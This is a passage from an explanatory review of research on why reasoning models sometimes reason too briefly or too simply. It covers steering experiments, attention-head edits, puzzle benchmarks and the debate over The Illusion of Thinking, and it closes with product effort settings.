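Across all four groups of attention weights, the differences in gradients between layers were about 16 to 33 times as large for bare answers as for detailed explanations. The gradients were also larger for bare answers, especially in the early layers. Li, Li and Zhou interpret this as a sign that bare answers are far from what the model learned in pretraining, so training on them might damage its existing abilities.

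Part of the gap may come from averaging, because the loss in this study is the mean over all tokens in the response. If the model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. If the same token follows 99 tokens of explanation, each with a probability of 0.9, the mean loss is 0.13. Length can't be the whole explanation, since longer responses taken from Wikipedia did not have the same effect. But GPT-4o's explanations may have been easier to predict than the Wikipedia facts.

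A large gradient at the start of training also doesn't necessarily lead to a large change by the end. Adam, the most common training algorithm, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a gradient 20 times as large doesn't move the weight 20 times as far. The gradient also shrinks once the model has learned the short format. Larger gradients are therefore a plausible reason why answer-only data harmed some models, but the study provides no evidence that they caused the harm.

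### Does a model set the length in advance?

If a model estimates in advance how much reasoning a question needs, training on easy problems could bias that estimate. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for such an estimate by fitting a probe, a linear formula that predicts the length of the reasoning trace from the model's activations at the marker that opens it. On MATH problems, predicted and actual length had a correlation above 0.8 for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

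This correlation shows that the activations contain information about length, but not that the model uses it. MATH has five levels of difficulty, so a probe that only detected how hard a question looks would also predict length fairly well. *How Much is Left?* (2026) finds that a linear probe can predict the remaining length of a response, but it avoids the word "plan" for this reason.

Sheng and colleagues therefore also intervened on the model's activations. They first subtracted the average activations for the easiest MATH problems from those for each harder level. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction and were longer for harder problems. Adding a multiple of the average vector to the model's activations lengthened its reasoning traces. Subtracting it shortened the traces and generally lowered accuracy. The final answer after the trace stayed the same length.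 The average vector worked mainly by changing the probability of the marker that closes the trace.

Adding a moderate amount of this direction raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.4% to 55.0% on AIME 2024, but only from 92.2% to 92.7% on MATH. Across five models, the average gain on three mathematics tests was between 0.5 and 2.4 points. The direction causally affects length, but the experiment doesn't prove that a model normally uses it to set the length before it starts.

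Any such estimate may also reflect how hard a question is for people more closely than how hard it is for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that as GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting rose, the length of its responses increasingly tracked human difficulty, and tracked it more closely than the model's own chance of failing. The model could therefore write too short a reasoning trace for a question that is easy for people but hard for it, even without training on simple tasks or examples.

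### Components behind very short traces

*ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) looked for the parts of a model that produce very short reasoning traces. It compared activations during GSM8K traces of more than 1,000 tokens and fewer than 100 tokens to find a direction for reasoning length in each layer. Steering three reasoning models towards shorter traces consistently lowered accuracy. Steering towards longer traces raised an 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy by about 10 points but lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's by about as much.

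The researchers then turned to attention heads, the units within each layer that look up information from earlier tokens. They selected the 2% of heads whose output pointed most strongly in the short direction and edited the output weights W of each one:

W → W(I − vvᵀ)

Here v is a vector of length 1 in the short direction and I is the identity matrix. The edit removes the part of the head's output along v and leaves the rest intact. It changes only 0.1% of the model's parameters. The table shows accuracy before and after.

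| Model | GSM8K, all responses | GSM8K, shortest 5% | Hardest MATH level, all responses | Hardest MATH level, shortest 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 90.8% → 93.5% | 96.3% → 96.6% | 90.3% → 91.2% | 89.4% → 95.8% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 82.3% → 89.0% | 88.9% → 97.1% | 85.5% → 85.9% | 78.6% → 95.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 79.2% → 83.3% | 88.5% → 92.5% | 75.5% → 74.9% | 91.5% → 93.8% |

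On GSM8K, the edit lengthened the shortest 5% of traces by about a quarter, from 73–79 tokens to 93–97, while the average length over all the tests changed by less than 7% in each model. Accuracy rose by 2.7 to 6.7 points on the easy GSM8K problems and by less than one point, if at all, on the hardest MATH problems. If the edit were correcting simplified thinking, one would expect larger gains on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

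The large gains among the shortest responses are harder to interpret, because the edit may have changed which questions get the shortest responses. The original models' shortest GSM8K responses were more accurate than their average response, so very short responses can't explain most of their errors on that test. On the hardest MATH problems, only the Llama model's shortest responses were clearly less accurate than its average.

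Sun and colleagues edited finished models and did not investigate where the short traces came from. The heads might have acquired their role from easy training problems, but researchers would have to measure them before and after such training to establish that. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report evidence in their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* that base models already contain directions for behaviours such as backtracking, and that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use them. Simple training might similarly make a model use these directions less without erasing them, so the model would still be capable of the behaviours.

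### Difficulty and the path of computation

A harder problem may change how a model computes as well as how long it reasons. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) treats the activations at successive tokens as points along a path, and defines the path's directness as the straight-line distance between its ends divided by its length.

Long paths are less direct simply because they have more steps. If every step went in a random direction, a path of 100 steps would end about 10 steps from its start, for a directness of 0.1, while a path of 400 steps would end about 20 steps away, for a directness of 0.05. Harder problems get longer traces, so their paths would look less direct even if the model computed in the same way as on easier problems.

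To correct for this, the researchers fitted a formula to each model and layer:

directness = a + b · log(number of tokens) + remainder

They then correlated the remainder with the problem's difficulty, which they estimated from the results of 32 models using Kordi and colleagues' formula. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families on 500 problems from each of three fields. The table gives the median correlations.

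| Problems | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logical satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Before the correction, the median for reasoning models on programming was −0.73. After the correction for length, harder programming problems have more direct paths, and this pattern is already visible in the first tenth of the trace. The pattern distinguishes reasoning models only in programming, since the correlation is close to zero in mathematics and about the same for both kinds of model in logic. The size of the programming result depends on the form of the correction, but the gap between the two kinds of model remained under all four forms the researchers tried.

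These findings are correlations. When Gjølbye and colleagues edited activations along the direction that encodes difficulty, larger edits did not produce correspondingly larger changes in the path. For simplified thinking, the main implication is that two traces of the same length can come from different computations, so restoring a trace's length may not restore the reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues found that longer traces recovered little of the lost accuracy.

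### Errors that multiply with the number of steps

Models sometimes fail on long problems because of errors unrelated to stopping early. In *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where the method stays the same but the number of steps, or hops, increases, such as multiplying longer numbers or tracking a state through up to 50 actions. As the number of hops grew, one or two types of error accounted for most of the decline in accuracy. On the 50-action problems, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from recalling the wrong name.

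At the token where such an error occurred, the activations usually contained evidence for both the right and the wrong answer. The researchers switched off attention heads one at a time and found some whose activity made the wrong answer more likely. Switching off any one of four such heads raised the average probability of the right token by about 0.6. This is causal evidence that the model could have produced the right token but other parts of the network suppressed it.

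They turned this into a method for correcting errors during generation. When the model's next-token prediction is unusually uncertain, a small second model picks three heads that may be causing an error. The method switches each head off in turn and takes a majority vote on the token. The table shows average accuracy on seven tasks, including results for a version of the method that is given the exact location of each error.

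| Model | Without correction | With correction | With known error positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 48.5% | 61.3% |
| Phi-3 | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 82.1% | 86.1% |

The researchers trained the second model on errors from five of the tasks. On the other two tasks, correction raised accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, with an average gain of 4.2 points across all eight. The heads' influence is therefore not specific to one task. Replacing the uncertain token with another helped little on the state-tracking task and hurt on two others, which suggests that the gains depend on switching off the right heads.

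Li and colleagues suggest that the harmful heads may respond to local patterns and so encourage shortcuts, which would be a form of misapplied reasoning. They did not test whether simple training problems had created these heads. They also excluded the few responses that answered without reasoning, so their results concern mistakes within written reasoning, not skipped reasoning.

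## Observations of finished reasoning models

Researchers who test finished reasoning models seldom know what those models were trained on. Their tests provide good evidence that models reason too little about hard problems, but weak evidence about why. Easy training problems could be the cause, but so could a token limit or a reward for short responses, as in the reinforcement learning experiments.

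### Puzzles of increasing size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: make n red and n blue checkers swap sides on a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
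- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers usually sampled 25 responses per puzzle size, and a program checked every move. R1 and Claude could write up to 64,000 tokens.

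On small puzzles, models without thinking did as well as those with it, or better. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones accuracy fell to almost zero with or without it. Reasoning traces first grew longer as the puzzles got larger, then began to shrink near the point where accuracy collapsed, although most were well below the token limit. This shortening was greatest in o3-mini and milder in Claude.

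A model that works less on a harder puzzle seems to be a clear case of shortened reasoning. Lack of a plan doesn't fully explain the failure, because accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping spelled out the solution method.

### What the critics explained

Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the models had scored zero on impossible puzzles. Giving up early on those is sensible. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They note that most models failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

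Lawsen also argued that the full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi doesn't fit in a response, estimating ten tokens per move. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) added in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* that small errors accumulate over a long list. Both arguments can be checked with arithmetic. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies 99.3% accuracy per move if every move has the same risk of error. The last column applies that rate to other puzzle sizes.

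| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 3% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | almost 0% |

The token limit matters only from about 13 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine. Accumulating errors explain much more of the failure. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a constant risk of error per move produces what looks like a sudden collapse. But the risk does not seem to be constant, since Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve.

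Lawsen suggests that the early failures occur because models choose not to write out long lists. In one replication, a model described the pattern and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." He therefore asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. Such programs are probably common in training data, and Shojaee and colleagues observe the same of the puzzles' standard solutions. Writing one shows that a model has learned the method, but not that it can follow the method for 255 moves.

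*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the output-length explanation more directly. Each request asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, starting from the position the previous request had reached. No single response had to be long, yet the model still began to fail at around eight disks. The number of tokens per request also fell once the puzzles were too hard. This version may be harder in some ways, because errors could still accumulate across requests and a model that starts in the middle has to work out where it is in the solution.

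Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, did better on River Crossing than earlier models. On solvable puzzles, it took as many as 100 pairs across with a boat for four, and it had little difficulty with a boat for two. The three-pair puzzle that earlier models failed also uses a boat for two, so their failure probably reflects the limits of those particular models more than of reasoning models in general. Gemini struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat for three, and it used the most tokens on those puzzles, so its effort on River Crossing rose with difficulty.

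Khan and colleagues tested o4-mini on River Crossing puzzles with and without the ability to run Python. Without it, the model declared some solvable puzzles logically impossible. When it could run code, it tested its first plan, found the mistake and solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tool but ran a faulty plan and presented the result. Code lets a model avoid writing out every step, so the experiment shows more about what a product with tools can do than about how much a model reasons without help.

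The accuracy collapse is thus partly due to long answers and, in River Crossing, to impossible questions. These factors explain the shrinking traces less well, because the shrinking occurred far below the token limit and again when Gemini answered in short stages. It is unclear whether the shrinking caused the failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini take turns on the Tower of Hanoi. The copies kept using many tokens on the large puzzles but started to struggle at four disks, often moving back and forth without end.

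### Newer models at the edge of their ability

Some 2026 models also write less when problems become extremely hard. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted mathematics problems into four levels, and models rarely solved any above the lowest. The figures are average output tokens per problem.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
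| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62,800 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26,800 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |
| GLM 5.1 | 56,100 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59,200 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |

Gemini wrote 26% less at the top difficulty level than at level 0 and DeepSeek 13% less, while the other two wrote slightly more. Among failed attempts, the drop was 36% for Gemini, 31% for DeepSeek and 27% for Claude Opus 4.6. These drops are larger partly because successful attempts at level 0 tend to be short, so excluding them raises the starting length. The models also switched strategies more often per 1,000 tokens on harder problems, which suggests they abandoned each approach sooner.

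On the tasks in *GIM* (2026), which each combine several kinds of thinking, token use instead rose roughly exponentially with difficulty for essentially every model. The two results are compatible if models put in more effort as problems get harder but less once a problem no longer seems solvable, as they did on the puzzles. But the tasks differ in too many ways to confirm this.

The kind of task also matters. On the visual puzzles in *MentisOculi* (2026), Gemini 3 used no more tokens at the fifth level of difficulty than at the third, whereas people took longer. People solved more than 60% of the hardest puzzles, while Gemini did about as well as people who had only five to ten seconds. These puzzles are better evidence of under-reasoning than the mathematics problems because they were clearly solvable. However, more reasoning text might not have helped Gemini find the solution.

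Models also differ in how well they match their thinking to a task's difficulty. *TuringSpace* (2026) gave ten models interactive spatial tasks and compared how long they thought about the hardest and easiest quarters of the tasks. Strong models thought longer about the hard tasks than the easy ones, while weak models thought almost equally long about both. The total amount of thinking did not distinguish strong models from weak ones.

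Many failures come after long reasoning. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 translated logic textbook material into a computer-checkable form, its failed attempts typically contained four to six times as many reasoning tokens as its successful ones. Hard items probably account for much of that gap, but a model that still fails after so much reasoning needs something other than more time.

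The wording of a question can also lead a model to reason in the wrong way. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that distilled reasoning models, by default, rechecked their reasoning on simple factual questions, where this hurt, and reasoned straight ahead on counterfactual arithmetic, where rechecking helped. The approach they used tracked irrelevant words more than the structure of the problem, and changing the first token of the trace could reverse it. So the models could recheck their work on the arithmetic but often did not start.

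### Whether effort adds up

Puzzles and exams can show that a model's effort falls, but not how much effort would have been right. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) suggest that an ideal model's reasoning length should be proportional to the question's complexity, which they define as the fewest elementary steps in any correct solution. Nobody can compute this complexity for an ordinary question, so they test two consequences of the proposal. A more complex question should get a longer reasoning trace, and two unrelated questions asked together should get a trace about as long as their separate traces combined.

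The first test used 40 tasks in mathematics, science, language and code, each written in 30 versions of increasing difficulty. For example, version 1 of a matrix task requires applying an update rule once, and version 30 requires applying it 30 times. In 10 of the 11 models, the rank correlation between version number and average trace length was at least 0.967. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, at 0.875. Its traces tended to get shorter as the language tasks got harder (−0.346), and their length was only weakly correlated with difficulty on the code tasks (0.151).

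This is substantial evidence against a general tendency to answer harder questions briefly. However, a rank correlation measures only whether the traces get longer, not by how much, so a model that added one word for every extra step would get a perfect score. It also counts any text as effort, including the restatements that *Light-IF* calls lazy.

The second test measures amounts. Zhang and colleagues joined 500 MATH questions into 250 pairs from different subjects. If C₁ and C₂ are the average trace lengths for the separate questions and C₁₂ is the length for the pair, the error is

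mean of |C₁₂ − (C₁ + C₂)| ÷ mean of (C₁ + C₂)

A perfect model would score 0. The 11 models scored between 0.322 and 0.528, and neither larger models nor those specially trained to control their length were reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.343. If two questions take 2,000 and 4,000 tokens separately, that score is equivalent to using about 2,000 tokens more or fewer than the expected 6,000 for both.

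The score doesn't distinguish traces that are too short from traces that are too long, so it isn't a measure of simplified thinking. It would also be above zero for a model whose trace lengths added up correctly on average, because trace length varies from one attempt to the next. In the paper's opening example, R1 used 1,197 tokens to answer a squaring question and 817 to answer a longer question that included it. Its accuracy was 38% on the first and 50% on the second, a gap that one more correct answer in eight attempts would produce.

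Zhang and colleagues then trained four models to spend as much effort on a pair of questions as on the two questions separately. A 14-billion-parameter teacher model answered each question and each pair eight times. From the correct answers, they chose one trace for each question and one for the pair, so that the lengths of the two single-question traces added up as closely as possible to the length of the pair's trace. As a control, they trained other copies of the models on traces chosen at random from the same correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

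| Model | Before training | Random traces | Traces that add up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 47.6% | 49.3% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 61.5% | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 54.5% | 57.5% | 59.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 59.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% |

Models trained on traces chosen by length scored between 1.2 and 3.1 points higher than models trained on randomly chosen traces. The smallest model's error on pairs fell from 0.528 to 0.314, and its correlation between difficulty and length on the code tasks rose from 0.151 to 0.914. The comparison is well controlled because both sets of models learned from the same teacher and the same questions. But the tests allowed only 10,240 tokens per response, which is tight for competition problems. If training on the chosen traces also made the models finish sooner, part of the gain could come from fewer unfinished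 answers.

### Open-ended problems

A response of any length can also be too simple in its methods. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, used GPT-4.1 to mark 28 elements of reasoning in models' traces. The elements include checking a step, working backwards from the goal, dividing a problem into parts and assessing one's own knowledge.

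The first version of the study covered 171,485 traces from 17 models and 54 from people who thought aloud. According to The Decoder, the main result was that on open-ended tasks such as dilemmas, the models used a narrower range of elements and mostly reasoned forward step by step, while people switched between strategies.

The current version has 192,212 traces from 18 models and 1,346 from people, and its result is less one-sided. Both people and models use fewer elements when a problem is poorly defined. But models monitor themselves less on such problems, while people do so more. Models also tend to start building a solution before setting out what the problem involves. In successful traces, both people and models first identify the relevant features and constraints.

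Starting on a solution too soon is close to simplified thinking, but the study doesn't compare easy problems with hard ones. Average accuracy was 62.4% on well-defined problems, 51.7% on intermediate ones and 57.5% on poorly defined ones, so the least defined problems were not the hardest. The study also adjusts its counts of elements for trace length. The Decoder describes one example in which a person solved a checkerboard problem with a short argument about the colours of the squares. R1 used too simple a method, listing coordinates one by one, and wrote an overly long trace of more than 7,000 tokens before it reached a similar idea.

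Li and colleagues also turned the patterns in successful traces into instructions. For a dilemma, the model had to identify the competing positions, propose ways to resolve them and work out where each would lead. The instructions raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 points on poorly defined problems and 18.8 points on dilemmas, but lowered weaker models' accuracy. The strong models could evidently reason this way but did not do so unprompted. The size of the gain is less certain because these questions have no answer key. GPT-4.1 judged the responses by comparing them with a response written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and may have scored them higher just for being well organised.

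### Uniform traces after training on maps

Part of the training history is known in *m2sv* (Shin, Buriek and Molybog, 2026), because the researchers did the last stages of training themselves. In their test, the model sees a street photograph and a map of the same intersection and has to choose which direction the camera was pointing. Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, scored 34.3%, barely above the 31.4% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on about 4,400 correct reasoning traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro raised this to 39.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 43.9%.

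The researchers ranked 200 of the questions by how long people took to answer them. Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces for the questions that took people longer. Both trained versions of Qwen wrote short traces of almost the same length for every question.

The trained models gave fixed, short responses regardless of difficulty, as one would expect from simplified thinking, yet their accuracy went up. The training didn't remove an ability to adjust length to difficulty, because the original Qwen model wrote long traces whose length had no consistent relation to difficulty. It is unclear whether the short traces reduced accuracy on the hard questions, because the comparison of accuracy by difficulty covers Gemini and a larger Qwen model but not the trained models. The larger Qwen model generally wrote more as the questions got harder, but its accuracy still fell to chance on the hardest third.

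The training data may have leaned towards easy questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers fewer than half of the test questions correctly, and keeping only its correct traces removes the questions it failed. Shin and colleagues report that training on all the traces gave slightly worse results, but they don't report whether it made the trained model's traces vary more in length.

A second spatial test more strongly suggests that training changed the models' habits. The trained models gained most on it when the prompt asked for a direct answer, while the original model did as well or better when the prompt asked for explicit reasoning. As in the controlled experiments on answer-only data, scores on the training task could rise without improving reasoning elsewhere, although here the training data included reasoning.

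### Effort settings in products

A short trace from a commercial model may have nothing to do with training, because developers now let users or software set how much the model reasons. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models, describes how GPT-5 sends each request to a fast model or a deeper reasoning model according to the request's complexity and the tools it needs. If that system misclassifies a hard question as easy, the user gets an over-direct answer from a model that was not designed to reason at length. Anthropic now recommends adaptive thinking with low, medium or high effort, according to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), although the paper's own experiments used a fixed token budget.

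Default and minimum reasoning settings vary too. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 use their highest effort unless the user lowers it. Gemini 3 Flash Preview has a minimal setting that still allows a little reasoning, and the lowest setting on Gemini 3.1 Pro is low. Two models on their lowest settings may therefore do very different amounts of reasoning, and differences between their traces may partly reflect the developers' choice of settings.

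More reasoning effort sometimes improves scores only modestly. On a coding test by its developer, GLM-5.3 scored 31.4% at high effort, using about 50,000 tokens per task, and 34.5% at maximum effort, using about 75,000. In *TuringSpace*, raising the effort helped only some of the four models tested.

A reasoning effort that is high enough for short problems can be too low for long ones, even when the model is capable of solving both. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 logic problems about what is in front of or behind what, each in two equivalent wordings. Raising the effort from none to low improved accuracy by 20.6 points. At medium and high effort, the model remained almost perfect on these problems up to size 1,024, although it still made mistakes in a separate test with longer chains. At low effort, agreement between its answers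 to the two wordings fell to 78.0% at size 1,024. The researchers set the effort themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often an automatic system would choose too low a setting.
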